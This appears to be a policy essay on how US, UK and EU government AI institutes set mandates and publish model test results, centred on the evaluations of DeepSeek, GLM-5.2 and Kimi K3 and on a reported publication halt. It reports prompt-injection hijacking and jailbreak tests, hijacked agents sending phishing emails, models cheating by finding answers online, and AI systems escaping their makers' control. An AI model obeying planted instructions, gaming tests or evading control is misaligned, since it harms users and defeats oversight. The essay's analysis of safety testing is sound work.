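The British government made a similar cut a few weeks before the consortium's new agreement became public. Its institute had begun in 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The mission covered harm to society, and in an early case study the institute examined whether a model's career advice varied with a person's class and sex.

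In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and said it would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". He set up a team with the Home Office to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said the institute's work wouldn't change. This was accurate about most of its other work, but it is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects.

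The institute interpreted its new limits fairly loosely. In 2025, its researchers and their academic partners published a study in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Political persuasion is close to the subject of free speech, and a more cautious institute might have avoided it. The institute also launched a £15 million international fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

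The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gets its mandate from the AI Act of 2024. The act requires companies with the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", which it defines to include harm to fundamental rights. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists four such risks for every company to assess. Bias isn't one of the four, but the act's broader definition still covers it. A commissioner who wanted to remove bias from the act's scope completely would need the European Parliament and the member states' governments to approve an amendment.

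| Topic | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute, from February 2025 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept | One of the four risks |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Kept | One of the four risks |
| Loss of human control | Included | Kept | One of the four risks |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Included | Continued through work on persuasion | One of the four risks |
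| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Covered by fundamental rights |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a priority | Added | Outside the four risks |

Japan's institute went further than the EU by listing fairness among ten criteria for evaluating AI in a 2024 guide. Researchers in several countries therefore still have an official reason to study bias.

The British change looks more like ordinary priority-setting than the American ones do. Kyle took bias off the list regardless of what the results might show, and he didn't tell the institute to look for a particular kind of political bias or to oppose foreign regulation. Universities and campaign groups can also test models for bias without the institute's help, but only after release, when problems are harder for a company to fix.

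### How DeepSeek's models compared

The center's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is the best example of a mandate leading to a published result. The White House asked for tests of Chinese models in July 2025, and the center published its evaluation on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

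The center used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies. To test for hijacking, researchers gave a model tools and a job to do, then hid a malicious instruction in material it would read along the way, such as an email. To test for jailbreaking, they used a known trick to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. They also asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives. The main results were:

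- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity, it solved over 20% more tasks.
- GPT-5-mini, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as the model in the cost comparison, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
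- R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading party narratives.

The last ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated such narratives in about 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. DeepSeek's rate was therefore around four times the American rate in Chinese but only about twice in English, the language most American users would choose.

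The lead in ability also depends on which American model is used for comparison. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* listed scores on eight benchmarks for most of the same models.

| Benchmark (% solved) | Subject | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 | 40.0 |
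| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 | 77.6 |

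The best American model won all eight comparisons, but DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them. Of the American models in the group, only gpt-oss had weights that anyone could download, as V3.1 did. The comparison between those two would have been the most useful for a reader choosing a model to run on their own computers, and V3.1 did better outside cybersecurity.

### Objections to the framing

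Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores somewhat support the first statement. The second is a policy conclusion, and whether it is right depends partly on how someone uses the model.

People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to servers in China, but people who run the downloaded weights on their own machines send it nowhere. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two situations by counting downloads while warning of risks to national security. He also says NIST's report, which he calls a "hit piece", contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Hartford makes AI models with the safeguards removed, so he has an interest in defending open models that refuse little.

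Some of his other objections are weaker. He complains that the center left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama. A wider comparison would have shown whether weak safeguards are common to open models or specific to DeepSeek, but the center did include gpt-oss, another open model. He also wanted a comparison with American models from 2020, which would be of historical interest but would do little to help anyone choosing a model in 2025. Tom's Hardware noted that the center had not tested DeepSeek's newer V3.2, but DeepSeek had released it only the day before the report came out.

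Hartford's objection to the private benchmarks is more serious, because outsiders can't check a test they can't see. However, a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then overstates its ability. The center found signs of an inflated score in a later DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the developer's chosen benchmarks put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, while the center's own set, which included non-public tests, put it about eight months behind. A good compromise would be to let independent researchers inspect the private questions if they agree to keep them secret.

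His best objection is that the center measured whether models repeat the Chinese government's narratives but didn't check whether American models repeat misleading claims by the American government. The center gave American models the same test, but they were never likely to fail it. Even if the measurements are accurate, the public learns a lot about the Chinese government's influence on AI models and nothing about the American government's. The White House asked only about Chinese propaganda, so the mandate distorted this part of the research by narrowing the question.

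### Do the measurements stand?

Defenders of the evaluation can reply that whether a model obeyed the hidden instruction doesn't depend on who ordered the test. The center's later reports also favored Chinese models on some measures, when politically corrupted measurements should have kept showing them to be worse at everything. The center had called DeepSeek's models more expensive in 2025, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and said it appeared to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models.

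The center also took precautions against picking tests to suit a conclusion. It says it committed to its set of benchmarks for V4 in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It then combined the scores with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

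*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

The center fits θ and δ to all the results at once, then converts ability to a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

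Even this careful method involves judgment. The center weighted five subjects equally, so a single cybersecurity test, on which V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, counted roughly as much as three mathematics contests on which both scored at least 93%. Giving mathematics more weight would have produced a smaller lag. The weighting is reasonable for a center with a security mandate, and readers can challenge it because it is published. The measurements therefore deserve more trust than Lutnick's summary of them, although the mandate may still influence which abilities count most.

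### Whether American models got the same published tests

The center ran many of the same tests on American models and published their scores. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, NIST tried 31 public hijacking attacks and used the most effective one against each model in each situation. The chart of results includes American models, but as reference points for judging a Chinese model.

The American models complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests, or about one in twelve, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. That might well have been the headline finding in a report on those models alone, but it looks reassuring next to DeepSeek's 94%.

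The center has published such reports on American models. In late 2024, it and the UK institute released joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's list of the center's work since it was renamed in June 2025 includes reports on models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese companies, but none devoted to a single American model. NIST has still published some unflattering results about American models. In an analysis of cheating on tests, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found answers online in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one. It found none for DeepSeek's R1.

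Much of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. The center needs consent from most American companies to test their models, but it doesn't need consent from Chinese developers who publish their weights. American developers also publish long safety reports, while Chinese developers generally don't, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. A government test of a Chinese model therefore adds more to what the public knows. Neither reason fully explains why the center published no separate report on gpt-oss, which has public weights and which the center had already tested. That was probably because the White House had asked for published evaluations only of Chinese models.

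The UK institute had the opposite gap. The same article says its published tests covered only American systems until 2026, when it and the US center jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The author calls this gap a "free pass" for China. Reading both institutes' reports would have given a more balanced picture than reading either's alone, though few people outside the field are likely to read both.

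### How much the work changed

The center's testing seems to have changed less than its instructions. Two sources familiar with the center told Transformer in July 2026 that it was continuing the frontier testing and research it had done under Biden. Its published work partly supports this. The center wrote about better ways to test for hijacking in January 2025, used such tests on DeepSeek that autumn, and still described hijacking as "a key area of focus" about a year after it began this work, according to NIST. The joint tests of late 2024 concentrated on biology, cybersecurity and software and didn't cover fairness, so dropping fairness from the mandate can't have removed much from the center's published model tests.

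Even the tests of Chinese models began before anyone ordered them. The former State Department official recalls seeing the center test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and says the results then "languish[ed]" for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. If that is right, the Action Plan mainly gave officials a reason to publish a kind of test the center was already running.

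The consortium probably lost more. Its members are outsiders who choose how much effort to put into government work, and they learned from the new agreement that fairness and content labelling were no longer wanted. The group on chemical and biological security also stopped work for a time, even though every version of the center's mandate had included that subject. The pause may have done more harm than the new wording. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was also dismissing dozens of NIST employees at the time of the new agreement, so the wording may not have been the main obstacle.

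None of this shows how well the frontier testing is going. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their 2026 models, credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The center may have reported its findings privately or had too few people to find as much. Outsiders can't tell which, and they probably wouldn't notice if a subject disappeared from the confidential tests.

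### The case for a narrower mandate

A small body does better work if it doesn't try to cover everything. With about $10 million a year, the center can hardly employ specialists in biological weapons, hacking, employment discrimination and election rumours. A government tester also has the most to offer on security, because it can work with the intelligence agencies. A university team doesn't need their help to study whether a released chatbot gives men and women different advice.

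A focus on security also has political advantages. When Lutnick renamed the center, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The unanimous committee vote for the center's bill a year later suggests he was right about that support. A center that published findings on race or political speech would have made enemies in Congress, and the CDC's experience with gun research shows how much a few determined opponents can damage a small program.

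Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, takes the opposite view, that the new name marks a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". This interpretation fits Lutnick's statement better than it fits the center's published tests, most of which would have made sense under the old name. But a director who wanted to drop research on long-term risks could cite the new wording as authority.

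The argument for focus supports choosing security over fairness, but not publishing full reports only on foreign models or making the center lobby against foreign regulation, since both take staff away from testing the models most Americans use. The word "demonstrable" is also a problem if officials take it to mean that a danger must already have caused harm, because testing a model before release is meant to find dangers before they do. By September 2026, there had been enough reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control for Trump to ask companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. The center has since published advice on preparing for incidents during model training and testing, so it evidently considers some of these risks demonstrable enough.

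## Who decides whether test results are published

Researchers may be free to study a subject but have no say in what the public hears about it. This happened to NASA's climate scientists from 2004 to 2006. Their case is a useful comparison for AI testing because the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigated it in detail.

### NASA's press office and climate science

Fourteen senators asked for the investigation in September 2006. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), which drew on interviews with 59 people, concluded that NASA's headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases. It found no evidence that anyone had interfered with the research itself. Scientists went on publishing in journals and speaking at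 conferences, and none of 287 authors surveyed at four NASA centers knew of managers suppressing a colleague's research.

NASA's climate-related news releases fell by three-quarters between 2004 and 2005, from 48 to 12, while its total releases fell by only 7%, from 734 to 681. A former press officer told investigators that a political appointee had complained in October 2004 of "too many" climate releases, but the investigators found no direct evidence that anyone acted on the complaint.

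The investigators could confirm only one case in which the press office refused a release outright. That release, in 2003, was about a study which found that hydrogen leaking from fuel cells could damage the ozone layer. President Bush was promoting hydrogen cars at the time. The California Institute of Technology, whose scientists had worked on the study, put out its own release the same day.

More often, the office changed the timing, the wording or the outlet. It moved a press conference on air pollution from October 2004 to December, after the presidential election. Three people on the planning call said a senior press official had let a Dutch partner go ahead before the election because American media were unlikely to notice. The office also turned several draft releases into web pages, which journalists seldom read.

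In 2005, a NASA scientist wrote a press release titled "2005 Ozone Hole Fifth Largest on Record". The draft began by saying that the hole was larger than the year before. A political appointee asked, "Can't we say something positive, this is very negative." The published version began by saying that the hole was "smaller than in previous years". This was technically correct, since the record dated from 1998, but reporters then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking. The appointee would hardly have made the same request about a draft with good news, so the edit fails the opposite-answer test.

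In their defence, the press officials said scientists sent them miniature research papers that the public wouldn't understand, and one career press officer agreed that scientists sometimes exaggerated. Some of the disputed edits came from other scientists at headquarters. The office also put errors into a release about newly formed stars, a subject with no obvious political significance. The investigators still considered the complaints of political interference more persuasive than the defence, but found no credible evidence that NASA's leaders or the White House had directed it.

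They couldn't determine how long the office had held most drafts, because nobody had kept proper records of when drafts arrived or who changed them. By then, some scientists were toning down their drafts in advance. One press officer advised a scientist to settle for a web page because seeking a news release on climate was a "waste of time".

The damage to public knowledge was probably modest, because anyone who read the journals could find the results and other institutions could measure the ozone hole. When a government AI institute tests an unreleased model, there are often no published results and no other institution able to test the model. NASA also had a founding law that required "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of its results, which gave the investigators a standard to apply. The US center has no founding law, although bills before Congress include publication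 clauses.

### The documents NIST held back

In October 2024, a few dozen researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI systems, or trying to make them misbehave. NIST organized the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the participants had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They had also found that some categories in NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI were too vague to use in practice. The second finding may have been more useful, because companies were using that guide to test their own products.

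NIST had not published the report. WIRED's unnamed sources said it was one of several AI documents held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One person who had worked at NIST said publishing papers had become very difficult even under President Biden.

If these sources are right, this was an unusually pure chilling effect, because NIST's managers were reacting to a government that had not yet taken office. CDC officials, by contrast, gave up gun research after Congress had already taken the money away once.

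One document's delay can be traced, though nothing shows that it was among those WIRED's sources meant. Lane (2025), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, proposed ways to find out whether AI standards do any good. According to a note on the first page, NIST had approved the paper for release as a public draft "as of November 2024" and would publish it. The paper appeared online in June 2025 with that note still in place. In 2026, NIST released a report with much the same purpose, to "sketch a possible approach" for judging whether AI standards meet their goals.

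A paper on how to evaluate standards is an unlikely target for political censorship. Its delay may have owed more to departing staff and new managers who wanted to read everything first. NIST also kept releasing other work on AI safety in January 2025, including a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. The red-teaming report is a more plausible case of political caution because it dealt with misinformation, which NIST dropped from several of its instructions soon afterwards. But the claim about motive rests entirely on people whose names and positions are not public.

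### The order of 2 June and the reported halt

The dispute over the center's own test reports began with President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies would share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

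The order does not mention the center. In this part of the order, the commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not require anyone to stop publishing, and its classified process covers cyber abilities but not biological weapons, deception or the other subjects the center studies.

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. They said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The reason was a growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.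 The center would keep testing models for the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, so the pause may have come from a dispute over responsibilities as well as from security concerns.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The center did not respond to Gizmodo. Transformer later stated as fact that the administration had stopped the center's reports. It also noted that in May, before the order, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

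The order is therefore on the public record, but the accounts of the instruction, its scope, the reasons for it and Cairncross's part in it all come from anonymous sources. The Journal's sources described a pause in public reports on the center's model reviews. If officials meant to pause all of those reports, the pause was short.

### What appeared anyway

On 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's article, NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. The cover is dated 8 July. The assessment may have spent those nine days waiting for clearance, but it gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so staff were still updating it.

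CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also contains cyber results for American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The center published this measure of Mythos's ability to attack software five weeks after officials had reportedly stopped its reports partly because of Mythos. Officials either meant the instruction more narrowly than the Journal's sources described, or had relaxed it by July.

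The American center and the UK institute released the next report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), within a week, on 23 July. Moonshot, another Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In one test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

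The testers also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of this. Criminals looking for a free and cooperative model could have used that information. Officials published the finding anyway, and there were good reasons to do so. The model's weights were about to become public, so attackers would soon have found out for themselves, and publishing gave defenders a few days' warning.

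Having a foreign partner may have helped get the results published. The UK institute (AISI) did not need the White House's permission to publish. That month it reported its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it had also announced that it would test Kimi K3. AISI would probably have published alone if the Americans had stayed out.

The center later assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August. In October, it published guidance for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. The last of the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is "Share Information Publicly". The NSA also decides how the government classifies models under the June order.

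The center still publishes some of its work, although the Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that it "has stopped publishing its research". Sixteen days after that report, the center released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model, for instance to make a weapon. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

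The center's list of releases in early December is consistent with a narrower halt that applied only to American models. Since June, NIST had released assessments of Chinese models and guidance on methods, but no report devoted to an American model. The same was true the year before, so the public record would show almost no trace of such a halt or of its lifting.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the administration's security goals, praised the NSA, and asked only that officials let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports help American researchers build better tests, and that businesses had learned from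 them about the security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

Budd also believed that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text is less clear. It tells several agencies to share assessments "as appropriate", then gives the director "such a determination". That phrase could refer to sharing or only to which models count as covered, so a researcher who wanted to see a result would not know whom to ask.

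In 2025, the center reported how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government propaganda. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, complained in a 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the center had stopped publishing such results for newer Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why officials had blocked the center's reports and requested answers by 1 September.

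The assessment of GLM-5.2 supports the first complaint. It covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests, but not propaganda or censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment also omits these topics, but the testers explained that Moonshot's hosting of the model had limited them to a few cyber tests. There is no obvious security reason to keep propaganda results secret, since they wouldn't help a hacker. The White House had also asked for these tests in 2025, and they tend to make Chinese models look bad. The center may have stopped running them. Khanna's letter assumes that the findings exist and that officials are refusing to publish them, but the published record can't establish either.

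Neither letter is independent evidence that the halt occurred. Budd referred to "reports" of it, and Khanna's footnotes cite the Journal and Transformer. The Journal, Gizmodo, Transformer and the two members of Congress may be relying on the same anonymous sources.

### The case for secrecy

Test results on a model's hacking skills can help an attacker choose a model and find the weak points in its safeguards. Out of similar caution, Anthropic had first given Mythos to a limited group of organizations that could look for security flaws before criminals did. The June order reflects the same worry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector".

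Secrecy keeps test questions out of models' training data and may encourage intelligence agencies to share their methods with the testers. Where access is voluntary, companies may be more willing to give it to the government if embarrassing results stay private. The order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

These are good reasons to withhold some details for some time, but they don't justify withholding every result. The Kimi K3 assessment reported how far the model got through the simulated attack but did not describe the steps. Once a model is public, skilled attackers will probe it whatever the government publishes. Hospitals and small banks are less able to run their own tests, and they need to know what attackers can now do so they can decide how quickly to fix their software.

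Secrecy also makes government decisions harder to judge. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the department cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. It may have been right to keep the jailbreak secret while Anthropic dealt with it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger justified shutting down two leading models worldwide.

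The senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could divide a test report in the same way, as the Pentagon does with some reports on its weapons. The public part would give the model's name, the type of test and the result, and the secret part would contain the prompts and attack methods. But if officials described reassuring tests in detail and alarming ones in a vague sentence, they could mislead readers much as NASA's press office did with the ozone hole. The senators also asked whether independent experts could join the classified benchmarking. Experts with security clearances could check that the public summary matched the secret report.

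Delaying publication makes sense when somebody can fix the danger. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, which protects users and puts pressure on the maker. A set deadline is essential, because an official who may hold back a result until it is "safe" to publish can delay it indefinitely.

AI models may change too fast for a 90-day delay in publishing test results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The center's report on GLM-5.2 was up to date for four weeks, but a report published 90 days after the model's release would have appeared a month after its successor. It would be better to publish the verdict at once and the method later. If a company is about to fix a flaw and even the verdict would help attackers exploit it before then, a delay of two or three weeks would hurt readers much less than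 one of three months.

### How true results can mislead

Partial or delayed release of test results can still give the public an accurate picture if officials treat all results alike, but selective release can't, even if every published result is true. *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, by James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, explains why.

In one computer model, scientists compare a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Those who think the new option is promising try it a fixed number of times and report how often it worked. A propagandist reads all the studies and shows policymakers only those in which the new option happened to do badly.

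A propagandist can use results that are misleading by chance. Suppose the new option succeeds 55% of the time. If each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will record four or fewer successes, making the new option look worse than the old one. With 100 trials per study, about 13% of studies will make it look worse, and with 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand will.

A policymaker who starts out undecided between a true success rate of 55% and one of 45% can update with Bayes's rule. The odds in favour of 55% become

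(0.55 / 0.45)^(*successes* − *failures*)

Forty studies of ten trials each should produce about 220 successes and 180 failures. A policymaker who sees all forty studies will favour the right answer by about 3,000 to 1. But around ten of the studies will look bad, with perhaps 35 successes and 65 failures between them. If the policymaker sees only those ten and assumes they are a fair sample, they will favour the wrong answer by about 400 to 1.

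AI tests can be small enough that their results vary widely by chance. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second set of ten attempts would have about a 35% chance of no successes and a 26% chance of two or more. By choosing which set to release, an office could make the same model look harmless or dangerous.

Officials can also mislead readers by being slower to approve bad news, even if nobody chooses between repeated runs. Suppose an institute tests 100 models and 30 fail, and officials publish 90% of the passes but only 30% of the failures. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this could easily arise if failures need an extra security review and some never get through it.

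| | Passed | Failed | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Results published | 63 | 9 | 72 | 12.5% |
| Results withheld | 7 | 21 | 28 | 75% |

Readers see 72 reports, of which nine describe failures, so they conclude that one model in eight fails when the true figure is nearly one in three. In general, if a share *f* of models fail and officials publish failures with probability *r*_F and passes with probability *r*_P, the failure rate that readers see is

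*f* *r*_F / (*f* *r*_F + (1 − *f*) *r*_P)

Here that is 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5%. If 1,000 models were tested, readers would still see about 12.5%, and the larger sample would make them more confident in it. If officials published passes and failures with the same probability, even a low one, the published rate would be right on average.

Now suppose the institute also announces that it ran 100 tests. Readers can then see that 28 results are missing. The true failure rate is between 9%, if all 28 were passes, and 37%, if all 28 were failures. Readers still can't tell where in that range it lies, but they know that 12.5% may be wrong.

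To estimate the true failure rate more closely, readers need to know something about how officials choose which results to publish. In this example, officials are a third as likely to publish a failure as a pass. The published odds of failure are 9 to 63, or 1 to 7. Multiplying them by three gives odds of 3 to 7, which correspond to the true failure rate of 30%. Officials will rarely admit to a ratio like that, and they may not know it. A simpler remedy is to publish whether each test was a pass or a fail, even where the rest of the report stays secret.

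Officials with honest reasons for secrecy would also benefit from this. A suspicious reader who knows only that 28 reports are missing may assume all of them are failures and settle on 37%, which is also wrong. If the US center regularly announced how many American models it had tested, the public would at least know how many results it hadn't seen.

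## Dependence on appointed leaders, small budgets and company access

An official who withholds a finished report usually leaves some trace, such as a draft or colleagues who remember it. Research can also change direction without a written ban or a decision to withhold anything. Staff may choose safer projects because they expect another new director, an urgent assignment may take up the only free team, or testers may hesitate to upset a company whose next model they want to see. The US center was exposed to all three pressures in 2026.

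### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and lost the job that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, whose unnamed sources said that the White House had forced Burns out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department said it chose someone else while Burns was still in the "onboarding process", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Neither account mentions his research plans.

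It is reasonable to worry about a director who used to work for a company the center tests. But a rule against such people would have excluded Burns for his work at OpenAI too, along with Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI who was the center's head of AI safety when Transformer described its staff in July. If the Post's sources are right, officials objected to one particular company. Other staff with ties to Anthropic could reasonably conclude that they should avoid attention, although there is no public evidence that any of them changed their work.

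Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting director. The center still had no permanent director in November.

A four-month study that began on the day Burns arrived would have ended after both he and Fall had left. Researchers who expect such turnover have good reason to prefer short projects, or ones that any director would approve, such as testing a Chinese model for hacking skills. A long study of whether American models disable their monitors is riskier, because a new director may cancel it halfway through.

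As acting director, Raman can approve the same projects as a permanent director, but also runs an agency with about 185 times the center's budget and may have less time to defend a controversial study. A busy superior may also leave researchers alone. Three days after Fall's resignation became public, the center published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute, and it has released other work since. The vacancy didn't stop research, but outsiders can't see which proposals, if any, staff postponed until they knew who would be in charge.

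### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters summarized a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

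Two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line, which may have been this plan in practice or a separate arrangement. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, according to the AP story that ABC News carried in November.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that political officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Informal oversight makes this harder to check. If a White House adviser suggests in a phone call that a study can wait, staff may treat the suggestion as an instruction, and Congress will have no document to request. Cairncross was also reportedly among the officials who told the center to pause its public reports in June. If he had been helping to manage the center since April, he could have influenced both which studies went ahead and which results it published.

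Supporters expect the move to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center lacked influence in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the center's leaders closer. In January, Kratsios told a House committee that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

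Both readings could be right, since the White House may pay more attention to the tests it asked for and discourage tests it doesn't want. The center's influence would also depend on its new supervisors' standing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June, and by October the president had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy.

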